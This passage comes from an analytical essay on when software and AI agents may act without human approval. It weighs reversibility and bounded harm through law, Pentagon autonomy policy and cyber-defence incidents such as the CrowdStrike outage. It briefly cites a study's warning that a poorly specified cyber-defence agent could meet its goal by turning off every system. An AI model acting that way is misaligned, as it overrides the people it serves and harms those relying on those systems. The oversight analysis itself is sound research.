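The decision rule for machines has the same weakness. If 0.5% of the software's mistakes are irreversible, acting costs about £105 and the software should act, but if 2% are irreversible, it should ask. The software would take about 20,000 actions to make 200 mistakes. On average, one of those would be irreversible in the first case and four in the second, so an operator who saw two or three would still not know which case applied. The rule is much easier to trust at the extremes, such as when tested backups cover everything the software can touch, or when a single mistake could destroy a company.

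### Rare mistakes and many actions

A mistake that is very unlikely in one action can become likely over many. Suppose each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an irreversible error, and the machine acts 100,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

For 10,000 actions the chance is about 10%, and for 300,000 it is about 95%.

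AI agents already act on this scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool uses by the company's models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and some may have been simulations. Most of the irreversible actions were presumably not mistakes, but if one in 1,000 was, the sample would contain about eight irreversible mistakes.

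Repeating the action does not by itself change the result of the rule, because it multiplies the costs of acting and asking by the same factor. With a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £2 million, the average permanent loss is £20 per action, while asking costs £200. Over 100,000 actions, asking would cost £20 million to avoid an average permanent loss of £2 million. The operator should therefore let the machine act, even though a disaster will probably happen at least once in that many actions.

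This reasoning fails if one disaster would ruin the operator. A company with £1 million in reserve may not survive a £2 million loss early on, in which case it would never collect the later savings. Limiting the worst case helps here even if it barely changes the average, because it can keep any single loss small enough to survive.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and an agent must stop for a person's authorisation when its total reaches a set limit. This would catch a long series of steps that each look minor. The scoring needs care, however, because if the scores simply add up, 100 routine emails that score 0.1 each would use ten times as much of the budget as one destroyed archive that scores 1.

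The 63% figure also depends on errors being independent. If identical copies of a program fail together, more years will pass without a disaster, but the years with one will be worse, even if the average number of errors stays the same.

### A victim who can answer back

Two kinds of mistake can do the same harm on average but differ in what the victim can do afterwards. If a bank's software wrongly freezes a customer's account, she can demand an explanation, dispute the decision, recover her money and make the bank correct its records. These remedies matter apart from their cash value because they let her make the bank justify its decision and show other people that she did nothing wrong. A person killed by mistake can do none of this, though relatives may act on that person's behalf.

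American courts have had to decide when a government may act first and hear the person later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off someone's welfare payments. It quoted a lower court's view that cutting off a destitute person without a prior hearing was "unconscionable", even though a review was available afterwards. The state could repay the money later, but the person might have lost "the very means by which to live while he waits".

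Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c*, 1976), the court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. The court weighed the person's interest (roughly the victim's loss in the decision rule), the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards (roughly *p* and *r*), and the burden on the government (roughly *d*). Eldridge would receive full back payment if he won. Disability benefits also did not depend on financial need, so a wrongful cut-off was less likely to leave someone destitute. The court still accepted that the hardship could be significant because the process took more than a year.

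These cases support requiring repair before the interruption causes serious harm. But *Eldridge* is a weak precedent for acting at machine speed. Before his payments stopped, officials told Eldridge their provisional decision and the reasons for it, let him see his file, and gave him a chance to reply in writing. The court relied on these safeguards, and a machine that acts within milliseconds offers none of them beforehand.

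More therefore depends on redress after the event. The victim has to learn that a machine acted and why, and be able to reach someone with the power to correct the mistake.

Even good redress does not give permission to cause the harm. A thief who returns the money with interest has still stolen it. The prospect of redress weakens the objection to a fast mistake, but the operator still needs a positive reason to act without asking, such as an attack in progress.

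### The size of the loss and who pays it

A small permanent loss can matter less than a huge temporary one. A program with a 1% chance of deleting a duplicate photograph worth £5 has an average cost of 5p, so, like the junk email filter, it should not ask. Another program has a 1% chance of shutting down a payment system for a day, which would cost £30 million before engineers fully restored it. Its average cost is £300,000, so it should ask unless the delay would cost more. A rule based only on reversibility would stop the first program and allow the second to act without asking.

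Some designers of rules for AI agents treat reversibility and bounded harm separately for this reason. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list a task's reversibility separately from its criticality, which includes the severity of failure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions, but does not treat them as a substitute for assessing severity.

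The rule also adds up everyone's costs, while the operator may consider only its own. Suppose each mistaken block costs the operator £20 and an outside company £30,000 in lost orders, and 1% of blocks are mistaken. Acting without asking then costs £300.20 on average, more than the £200 cost of asking. But the operator bears only 20p of that, so it has a strong incentive to let the software act.

Counting outsiders' losses corrects the calculation, and Posner's formula also includes harm to third parties on the appropriate side, but the arrangement may still be unfair. An employee whose computer the software disconnects usually benefits from the software on other days and may have accepted the risk as part of the job. An outside company may get no benefit from the operator's security and may never have agreed to the risk. A general duty to wait for approval would not remove the problem, because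 waiting can also harm outsiders, for example when an infection spreads to their computers while a reviewer decides.

Compensation helps if there is money to pay it. In the case Posner decided, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which held at least $10 million of unsold stock. The distributor's threatened loss was financial, but it counted as irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction turned out to be wrong. An operator could similarly set money aside for outsiders its software harms. But a bond pays only up to its limit, and the victim still has to prove the loss. Posner acknowledged that the payment might also come too late to save the manufacturer.

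## Do military rules rest on these two conditions?

Military rules rest only partly on these two conditions. The US Department of Defense's public policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber tools, some missile defences and some non-lethal weapons from checks that apply to other autonomous weapons. This closely resembles the argument's distinction between network defence and lethal fire. But the department does not explain the exemptions, and reversibility fits at most one of them.

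### What the Pentagon exempts

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both lethal and non-lethal force and does not require anyone to approve each shot. Weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops use them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. These officials approve a type of weapon, and an approved weapon may then select and attack people without further approval. Premise 5 would forbid that, so the department evidently does not accept this premise.

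The directive does not cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review, but they still need testing and a legal review.

| Weapon that skips senior review | Must a person supervise it? | Must time be short? | Could a mistake kill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that attacks only targets a person has selected | The person selects the target | No | Yes |
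| One that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One that defends an uncrewed vehicle against equipment | Yes | No | Yes |
| One that applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment | No | No | Not by design |

"Non-kinetic" force works by something other than physical impact, such as radio energy. Only this last exemption resembles Premise 2, because it waives both the senior review and the supervision requirement when the effect is mild.

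The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles is based on speed. It covers attacks that are "time-critical" or that involve too many weapons at once for a crew to handle. The target must be equipment, but a machine can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003. A supervised battery guarding a base appears to fit this exemption, so the department does not require senior review for a kind of system that can make irreversible mistakes.

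When an uncrewed vehicle is under attack, time need not be short and there is no crew to protect. The remaining requirements are that a person supervises the weapon and that it targets equipment.

### Limits without numbers

Directive 3000.09 provides more clearly for bounded harm than for reversibility, a word it never uses. Every autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. These are the time and area limits discussed earlier, with approval required to exceed them. The department sets no figures for these limits, so a week-long search of a large area complies as fully as a four-minute flight at a single radar, provided the commander intended it.

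A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" if its design lets people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This condition is close to Scharre's damage potential. It has the same weakness as the isolation software with no counter, because it relies on the supervisor's speed, and the supervisor has the least time during a mass missile attack.

Officials also accept some mistakes. They aim to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and they say this does not mean never firing. They also aim to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures, which resemble *p* and *L* in the decision rule. A department that reasons this way can accept a small chance of an irreversible mistake if the benefit is large enough.

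### Following the cross-reference

Reversibility is part of the policy through another document. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons are exempt from the senior review if used in accordance with Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). Like Instruction 3200.19, the directive describes non-lethal weapons as intended to have "relatively reversible effects". It adds that these effects can be predictable.

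An autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it targets equipment and uses force that is neither lethal nor kinetic. Read together, the two directives seem to base this exemption on reversibility, but reversible effects are not enough to qualify. A device that heats people's skin until they move away can have reversible effects, yet an autonomous version would need senior review because it targets people. A launcher that fires a net to tangle a boat's propeller would probably need review too, because a net works by physical contact.

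Directive 3000.03E also excludes most of what the argument is about. It does not apply to cyber operations, or to anything else not designed mainly to incapacitate while minimising death and damage, "even though they may have these effects to some extent". The department therefore accepts that a cyber operation might have reversible effects, but excludes it because of its purpose. The directive also excludes many kinds of electronic warfare, including jamming, deception and radio-frequency countermeasures. Microwave weapons that disable electronics are not on that list, so some electronic attack may still be covered.

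Whether an autonomous jammer counts as a weapon is debatable. If it does, it is exempt from senior review only if its use accords with Directive 3000.03E, which does not apply to jamming. On one reading, a jammer cannot breach rules that do not cover it, so it is exempt. On another, only weapons governed by the directive can use the exemption, so the jammer needs review.

The lenient reading is probably the intended one. In the flow chart that helps officials decide whether a weapon needs review, the relevant question is only whether the weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and Directive 3000.03E is not mentioned. The 2012 version of the autonomy policy also gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of exempt force, but officials dropped that phrase in 2023. Even on this reading, nobody has to show that a particular jammer's effects are reversible before it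 qualifies for the exemption.

### Other reasons to leave cyber out

The department's exclusion covers all cyber capabilities, including malware built to wreck a generator. If the reason were that people can undo cyber effects, the department would have had reason to exclude only the capabilities whose effects are reversible. The same list includes mines, which kill people and can remain dangerous for decades, so neither reversibility nor bounded harm can explain why it covers both mines and network defence.

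Mines suggest a different explanation, that other rules already applied. The US had long-standing separate policies on mines, and it was writing separate rules for cyber operations at the time. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, a month before the first version of Directive 3000.09. The presidential directive required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. That threshold depends on how bad the effects might be, which is closer to bounded harm than to reversibility. But separate rules are an incomplete explanation, because a rule about who may authorise an operation does not settle how much the software may decide once the operation has started.

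Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because the Pentagon can evidently put secret programmes under a public rule. Armed forces rarely describe their cyber tools in public, and Directive 3000.09 is a public document. But so is Directive 3000.03E, which requires an official to identify classified programmes relevant to non-lethal weapons and coordinate them with the Marine Corps commandant, who manages the subject for the whole department.

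The best evidence suggests that the 2012 version left out autonomous cyber weapons because of bureaucratic divisions. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the drafters thought these weapons mattered, but a new policy on autonomy was already hard to get through the Pentagon. Adding cyber would have multiplied the number of offices that had to agree, and might have left them with no policy at all.

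The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), still divides the subject this way, with cyber operations, electronic warfare and human oversight of force in separate groups of provisions.

A rule can be sound for reasons its drafters never considered. Light regulation of a firewall may well be justified because a technician can reset it, but this has to be shown for the firewall itself. The directive's exclusion of cyber is not evidence that the Pentagon has examined the two conditions and found that cyber operations meet them.

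### Countermeasures that can stop

International law relies on reversibility more explicitly. A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally breach a state's obligations but is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. For example, if a government's hackers shut down another country's customs system, that country might block one of the government's networks to make the hacking stop.

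The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility (2001). Under Article 49, a state must take countermeasures, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume meeting its own obligations.

This is narrower than it sounds, because the second country can permanently wipe a server and still go back to respecting the first country's networks the next day, even though the data is gone. The commission partly closed this gap in its commentary. It accepted that states cannot always reverse every effect, but warned that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures are not supposed to punish.

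The rule also has a different purpose from Premise 2. Countermeasures are meant to persuade a state to comply. A block that will end when the hacking ends gives the hacking country a reason to stop, whereas a wiped server does not. In its 1997 ruling on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, the International Court of Justice also linked reversibility to inducing compliance, though it did not have to apply the reversibility requirement because it had already rejected the diversion as disproportionate.

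This reasoning is about measures that hit the right target, while Premise 2 is about mistakes. The commission said that a state that takes countermeasures on the basis of a wrong assessment does so at its own risk. If software blocks the wrong country's network, the operator's state may have acted unlawfully even if a technician lifts the block within a minute. The speed of the repair would mainly affect how much the state owes.

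Other rules on countermeasures fit the argument more closely. A state must normally announce its decision and offer to negotiate, but it may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without doing so first. The harm must be proportionate to the injury suffered, and countermeasures must not involve the use of force. A fast, limited and reversible response is therefore much easier to justify than a destructive one.

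These rules do not amount to Premise 5, however, because they cover only one kind of response. A state that suffers an armed attack may use necessary and proportionate lethal force in self-defence, and the law does not require the effects of that force to be reversible.

### When a temporary failure counts as an attack

In wartime, reversibility can affect which legal protections civilians have. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines "attacks" as acts of violence. People planning an attack must not direct it at civilian objects, and must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians. States disagree about whether an operation that causes only a temporary loss of function counts as an attack.

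Suppose malware disables the control computers of an enemy railway. No equipment breaks, and engineers restore service in two days by reinstalling the software. Under the legal position the French defence ministry stated in 2019, this would be an attack because the enemy has to act to restore the system. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, took the opposite view in a 2020 speech, saying that an attack requires expected physical damage and that loss of function alone is not enough.

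The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* leans toward Israel's position, listing reversible or temporary effects among the factors suggesting that a cyber operation is not an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack whatever the method. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts were divided. Most counted a loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts, and some of that majority would also have counted it if the repair required reinstalling an operating system.

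Under the American and Israeli approach, a reversible effect can bring fewer legal duties, much as it brings fewer checks under Premise 2. The French test comes closest to measuring reversibility by time and effort. It depends on whether the victim has to do the repair, so it distinguishes an effect that wears off by itself from one that somebody has to fix.

None of these tests depends on whether a person or a machine chose the action. They also concern the harm an attacker should expect, which may be much less than the worst a malfunction could do. Operators might reasonably expect a tool to freeze one military network for an hour, and so treat its use as less than an attack, but an unforeseen fault could spread it to a hundred civilian networks. Premise 2 is stricter because it requires a limit that holds whatever the machine does wrong.

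### Margulies on speed and proportionality

Margulies considers what changes legally when software chooses the response, concentrating on proportionality, which has a different meaning in each of three areas of law. In self-defence, it limits force to what is needed to end or repel the attack. In the conduct of war, it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For countermeasures, it depends on how the response compares with the original injury.

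All of these comparisons require judgment, and Margulies argues that autonomous software is poorly suited to it. The software may be biased, it may miss context that a person would notice, and the people responsible for it may not be able to understand its reasoning. AI models have become much better at picking up context since he wrote in 2020, so that weakness probably matters less now. But people still struggle to tell why a model chose one action over another.

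He nevertheless rejects a general ban, because states that break the law first would gain an advantage if victims always had to wait for a person. He would let states respond with autonomous software, both in war and below the threshold of force, as long as they take feasible precautions.

His approach can lead to different conclusions from Premise 2. Shutting down a country's payment system for a day because its hackers defaced a website would be reversible but far out of proportion. Permanently deleting stolen passwords from a server hackers are using to break into a power grid might be proportionate even though it is irreversible.

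A fixed limit is easier for a machine to follow than a duty to be proportionate. Suppose officials allow their software to disable at most 50 foreign servers. Disabling 50 might be a fair response to an attack that disabled 60 of their own, but excessive if the attack disabled only two. The software could scale the limit to the injury, but then the limit would depend on its own estimate of the injury, which an attacker might manipulate. A fixed limit is still useful as a backstop, but a proportionate response will often have to stop well below it.

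### New rules under discussion

Directive 3000.09 was still the Pentagon's policy in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The committee also wants a record of failures and near misses, which would help officials estimate how often these weapons make mistakes.

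The committee proposes an absolute ban on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This fits the argument well, since few mistakes would be harder to reverse or to bound. The draft is much more permissive about other lethal force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording keeps the directive's flexible standard and does not clearly require human approval of each attack.

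U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *S. 4682* (2026), defines "use of force" as kinetic force, whether lethal or not. That definition covers a rubber bullet but not malware that permanently destroys a hospital's records. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee adopted substantial parts of the bill.

LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a procedural vote to take up the defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, and that a new motion followed on 27 July.

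Diplomats have meanwhile negotiated in a UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December 2025, provisionally describes such a system by what it can do without a person intervening, which is to "identify, select, and engage a target". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with agreed elements of an instrument but no decision on whether the instrument should be a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128 and noted that the agreed text was not yet public.

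The same group had already recommended in its 2023 report that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Such limits can bound the harm from a lethal mistake, but they do not ensure that the bound is low. A weapon confined to one valley for one hour could still kill everyone it misidentifies there.

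## How well do automated cyber defence and jamming meet the conditions in ordinary use?

Some actions in cyber defence and electronic warfare meet the two conditions better than others. A blocked address, for example, is much easier to put right than a deleted file. Premise 3, however, is worded as if every action in these fields met both conditions. The table covers a single mistaken use of each of seven common actions. The times are rough estimates that assume someone has noticed the mistake and can correct it.

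| Action | What a mistake does | How people undo it | Time to undo one | What can limit the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Cuts off a customer, supplier or service | Delete the rule | Minutes | A cap on addresses, an expiry time |
| Isolate a computer | Stops its user from working online | Release it remotely | Minutes | Exempt devices, an expiry time |
| Suspend an account | Locks its owner out of everything with that login | Re-enable it or change the password | Minutes to hours | Exempt accounts, a cap on suspensions |
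| Delete a file | Loses data or breaks a program | Restore a copy | Minutes, or never | Quarantine, backups |
| Rebuild a machine | Erases its data and settings | Restore a backup | Hours to days | One machine at a time |
| Jam a radar | Hides aircraft from its operators | Stop transmitting | Seconds | Power, direction, frequency |
| Deceive a radar | Gives its operators a false picture | Stop transmitting and warn them | Seconds to minutes | The same, plus the operators' other sources |

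### Blocking traffic and isolating computers

Security software blocks traffic by adding a firewall rule that drops messages to or from certain addresses. An administrator can delete a mistaken rule in a minute. But the number of rules is a poor measure of harm, because one rule can cover a single address or 16.8 million. Unrelated businesses that rent space from the same hosting company may also share an address. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the number of addresses blocked, and it should come with a list of addresses that the software may never block.

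Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, now isolates computers automatically. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that began when a user opened a malicious file. Defender took 102 seconds to analyse the attack after detecting it, then 26 seconds to isolate the computer. An analyst who was already watching could perhaps have approved the isolation without adding much delay, but few companies have someone ready at all hours.

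The isolated computer keeps its connection to Microsoft's security service, so staff can release it remotely. The isolation applies only to workstations and ends automatically after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Organisations can exempt particular devices, though Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection. Microsoft's overview of these automatic actions mentions no limit on how many computers or accounts Defender may cut off at once.

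Staff cannot always release an isolated computer remotely, because isolation can also cut the connection they would use to restore it. The trackr.live blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may be unable to reach the security service once Defender isolates it. If a computer freezes while isolated, staff need a repair script that runs only on recent enough versions of Windows. Otherwise a technician may have to reinstall everything by hand.

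### Suspending accounts

A suspended account is quick to re-enable, but until then its owner can't use email, files or anything else that needs the same login. In April 2025 a fault at Microsoft locked people out of their accounts at many organisations. Microsoft's explanation, relayed by the security company SOCRadar, was that it had accidentally recorded some of the digital tokens that keep users signed in, instead of only information about them. It then cancelled the tokens, which set off false warnings that passwords had leaked, and the warnings led to the lockouts.

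*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is a first-hand report by an affected user. He suspected a false alarm but changed his password anyway because that was the easiest way to unblock the account. He could look up the reason for the block on his organisation's administration page, which most employees can't do. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave customers differing explanations, so even administrators may not have known at first whether the warnings were real.

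CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a further problem, taken from a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In a real incident in 2025, Defender responded correctly to a stolen password by disabling the account, forcing a password reset and restricting logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they took the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and called in senior managers.

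Enriquez also built a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an attacker who was using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the administrator's, and left the network's central login system inaccessible. An administrator could easily have reversed any one of those suspensions, but not after losing access too. Enriquez warns that attackers could deliberately provoke this. His test was small and he designed it to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how often this happens. An organisation can guard against it by exempting an administrator account reserved for emergencies from automatic suspension.

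### Deleting files and rebuilding machines

Quarantining a suspicious file preserves it so that it can be restored, but the computer may not work properly without it. In April 2010 an update led McAfee's antivirus software to mistake svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, for a virus. Computers running Windows XP lost their network connections and kept restarting, so many of them could not download the correction. Technicians had to go to those computers and replace the missing file.

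Rebuilding a computer means wiping it and reinstalling everything. An employee who keeps all her work on a server loses a few hours, but any work saved only on the computer is gone. Wiping also destroys any evidence on the computer of what an intruder did. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted by CSO Online, considers preserving that evidence a major advantage of isolation. Since software can isolate a computer first, there is seldom much reason to let it wipe one without approval.

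A restart is milder, but its effects depend on what the computer controls. An office computer is back in a few minutes, whereas restarting a chemical plant's controls at the wrong moment could ruin a batch or damage equipment. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent for industrial networks that trained on 14 days of traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process.

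### How often the software is wrong

Microsoft puts its confidence in Defender's containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from real use. This figure measures precision, the share of the software's detections that are correct. It suggests that up to one action in 100 may be a mistake, the same error rate as in the earlier example of when to act and when to ask.

According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack*, Defender contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If it took a similar number of actions and 1% were mistakes, it would wrongly cut off 1,200 people, or six or seven a day across all of Microsoft's customers. Even if each of them lost an afternoon, the harm would be small compared with the benefit of stopping many attacks.

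The same average could also come from one hospital losing 1,200 accounts in a single morning. Precision can differ between customers, because an engineer who logs in to many machines looks rather like an intruder. trackr.live notes that Microsoft has not published overall false-positive rates. Microsoft's QNET case study reports the timing of the isolation to the second but gives no figures for how long people wait for release after a mistake, which matters more for judging reversibility.

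### Permission in advance

Which actions to authorise was still a largely theoretical question in 2023. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. The study focused on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks, and drew on interviews with 23 experts from government, industry, academia and law.

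They reasoned that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, so it needs some authority in advance. But they considered some actions risky, such as temporarily stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer. They suggested levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm an error could do. The levels might also rise or fall with the threat, and some actions might always need a person's authorisation.

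Lohn and colleagues added that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval. An organisation that requires a junior analyst to get approval before shutting down the payroll server should have a good reason for letting software do it without approval. Speed is sometimes a good reason, but Lohn and colleagues pointed out that attackers may work slowly to avoid detection, and that defenders can sometimes slow their own network to give people time to catch up. They also warned that an agent with a poorly specified goal could achieve it by turning off every system.

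Microsoft's product has since put automatic responses into ordinary use, but it is much narrower than the agents in the study. It chooses from a short list of actions, so its mistakes are easier to predict and undo. More flexible agents are further from ordinary use. *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence* (Vyas, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and still found gaps in explaining agents' decisions, keeping their training up to date and building realistic networks to train them on. Ali and Fransen (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, wrote in *Set of ACR development guidelines* that attacks now happen at machine speed while the response is "still mostly at human speed".

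### The CrowdStrike failure

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of computers protected by its Falcon software. Falcon loads early when Windows starts and has deep access to the system, partly so that attackers cannot easily switch it off. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that help it recognise new kinds of attack. The faulty update was one of these files, and it relied on 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the twenty-first from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program failed to catch the mismatch because it also had a bug.

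CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, or about 1,800 for every second the file was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Withdrawing the file did little for the computers that already had it, because they loaded it again each time they restarted and often crashed before they could download the correction. To repair a computer, someone only had to start it in a restricted mode, delete one file and restart it. But in many cases that person had to be at the keyboard, and if the disk was encrypted they also needed a 48-digit recovery key.

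Making 8.5 million repairs at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours. The actual total was probably lower, since some computers recovered after repeated restarts and technicians automated part of the job. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

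The failure of almost any one of these computers would count as reversible, and the harm as small and bounded. The problem was that so many failed at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of them first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. Some cautious customers had already chosen to run older versions of Falcon, but that setting did not cover this type of file, so they received it too.

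The failure that day is a strong argument against sending anything to every machine at once. It is weak evidence about whether software can judge when to isolate a computer, because Falcon did not misjudge an attack or choose a bad response. Requiring a manager to approve the file might not have helped, since the fault was not obvious from reading it and the manager would probably have approved it. A trial on a few real computers would have exposed the fault within minutes.

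Defenders are also under pressure to update quickly, because a late update may not stop a new attack. Alspach (2026), in *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be...*, reports that Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, suggested that some outages in November 2026 came from organisations making pre-emptive repairs to prepare for AI attacks. That month, failures disrupted email for millions of Microsoft 365 users and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Levy's explanation is plausible, but it is an executive's opinion and not the result of an investigation.

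### Jamming and deceiving a radar

A jammer transmits radio energy on a radar's frequencies so that the radar's operators cannot pick out the echoes from aircraft. When the jammer stops, the radar works again almost immediately. The computer scientist Neil Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, treats jamming as a model of "relatively reversible damage" in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (2010).

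Distance also limits the reach of jamming, but not of malware. In open space a jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a receiver ten times as far away gets 1% of the power. This bound is looser than it seems, because even a distant jammer can drown out a radar's echo. The radar's signal has to travel to the aircraft and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and an aircraft ten times as far away returns an echo one ten-thousandth as strong.

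An automatic jammer that targets the wrong signal might blind a friendly radar, or a civilian one that uses nearby frequencies. Its operators can reduce this risk by fixing its power, direction, frequencies and maximum transmission time beforehand. Armed forces publish much less about jamming mistakes than security companies publish about their own mistakes, so the case for jamming is based more on physics than on a record of safe use.

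Deceiving a radar is riskier, because its operators may not know that anything is wrong. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) describes Israel's 2007 air raid on a Syrian nuclear reactor. Israel allegedly fed Syria's air defences a false picture of the sky, and its aircraft flew in unnoticed. The Syrians could get an accurate picture back afterwards, but the reactor had already been bombed.

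A false radar picture can do similar damage by accident. In 2003, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track before Patriot shot down the F-18. The interference did no lasting damage to the radar, but it contributed to a death. Jamming and deception meet both conditions fairly well if we count only their effects on the radar, but they can fail both if people or machines must make lethal decisions before the radar picture is accurate again.

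### Cyberattacks designed to be reversible

An attack on someone else's network is harder to undo than a mistake on one's own, so Rowe proposed four techniques for building the means of reversal into the attack.

One way to make a cyberattack reversible is to encrypt the victim's programs or data and release the key when the fighting stops. The victim can try to restore everything from backups, but may struggle to find what the attacker changed or may lack staff trained to repair it.

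The second is to scramble data according to a recorded recipe. Computers store data as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker could swap two blocks of a program, add 13 to every byte (starting again from 0 after 255, so 250 becomes 7) and attach two bytes at the end. To reverse this, the attacker removes the extra bytes, subtracts 13 from the rest and swaps the blocks back. If the victim restores only part of the system from a backup, the recipe may no longer work on the rest.

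The third technique is to intercept messages and store them for later delivery. Rowe suggested that an attacker could hide the locations of its own units while letting reports of casualties through, so that the Red Cross could reach the casualties. The fourth is to display false error messages and later reveal that nothing was broken. This technique requires the least repair, but it can leave people distrusting their computers for a long time.

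All four techniques depend on the attacker being willing to reverse the effect. Unless the damage was faked, the attacker must also keep the key, recipe or stored messages safe. Rowe proposed that a neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the key. It could also repair each side's systems in alternating stages, so that neither gained much of an advantage. He also wanted attackers to sign their attacks digitally, because victims need to know who can reverse the damage, but attackers who prefer to stay anonymous have a reason to refuse.

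The key may not be enough to undo the harm. A victim who disconnects from the internet to stop an attack also prevents the attacker from repairing the damage. The Georgian websites that attackers flooded and defaced during the 2008 war with Russia were fairly easy to repair. But Rowe noted that the government had been unable to tell citizens what to do during the attack, and repairing the sites could not undo that.

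These designs could still help with mistakes. An operator who encrypts the wrong computer can release the key as soon as someone notices, but a wiped computer can't be recovered that way. But the designs satisfy only half of Premise 2, because a key does not limit how many computers the software encrypts or what happens to people who need those computers in the meantime.

### Strategic advantages and a duty to do less harm

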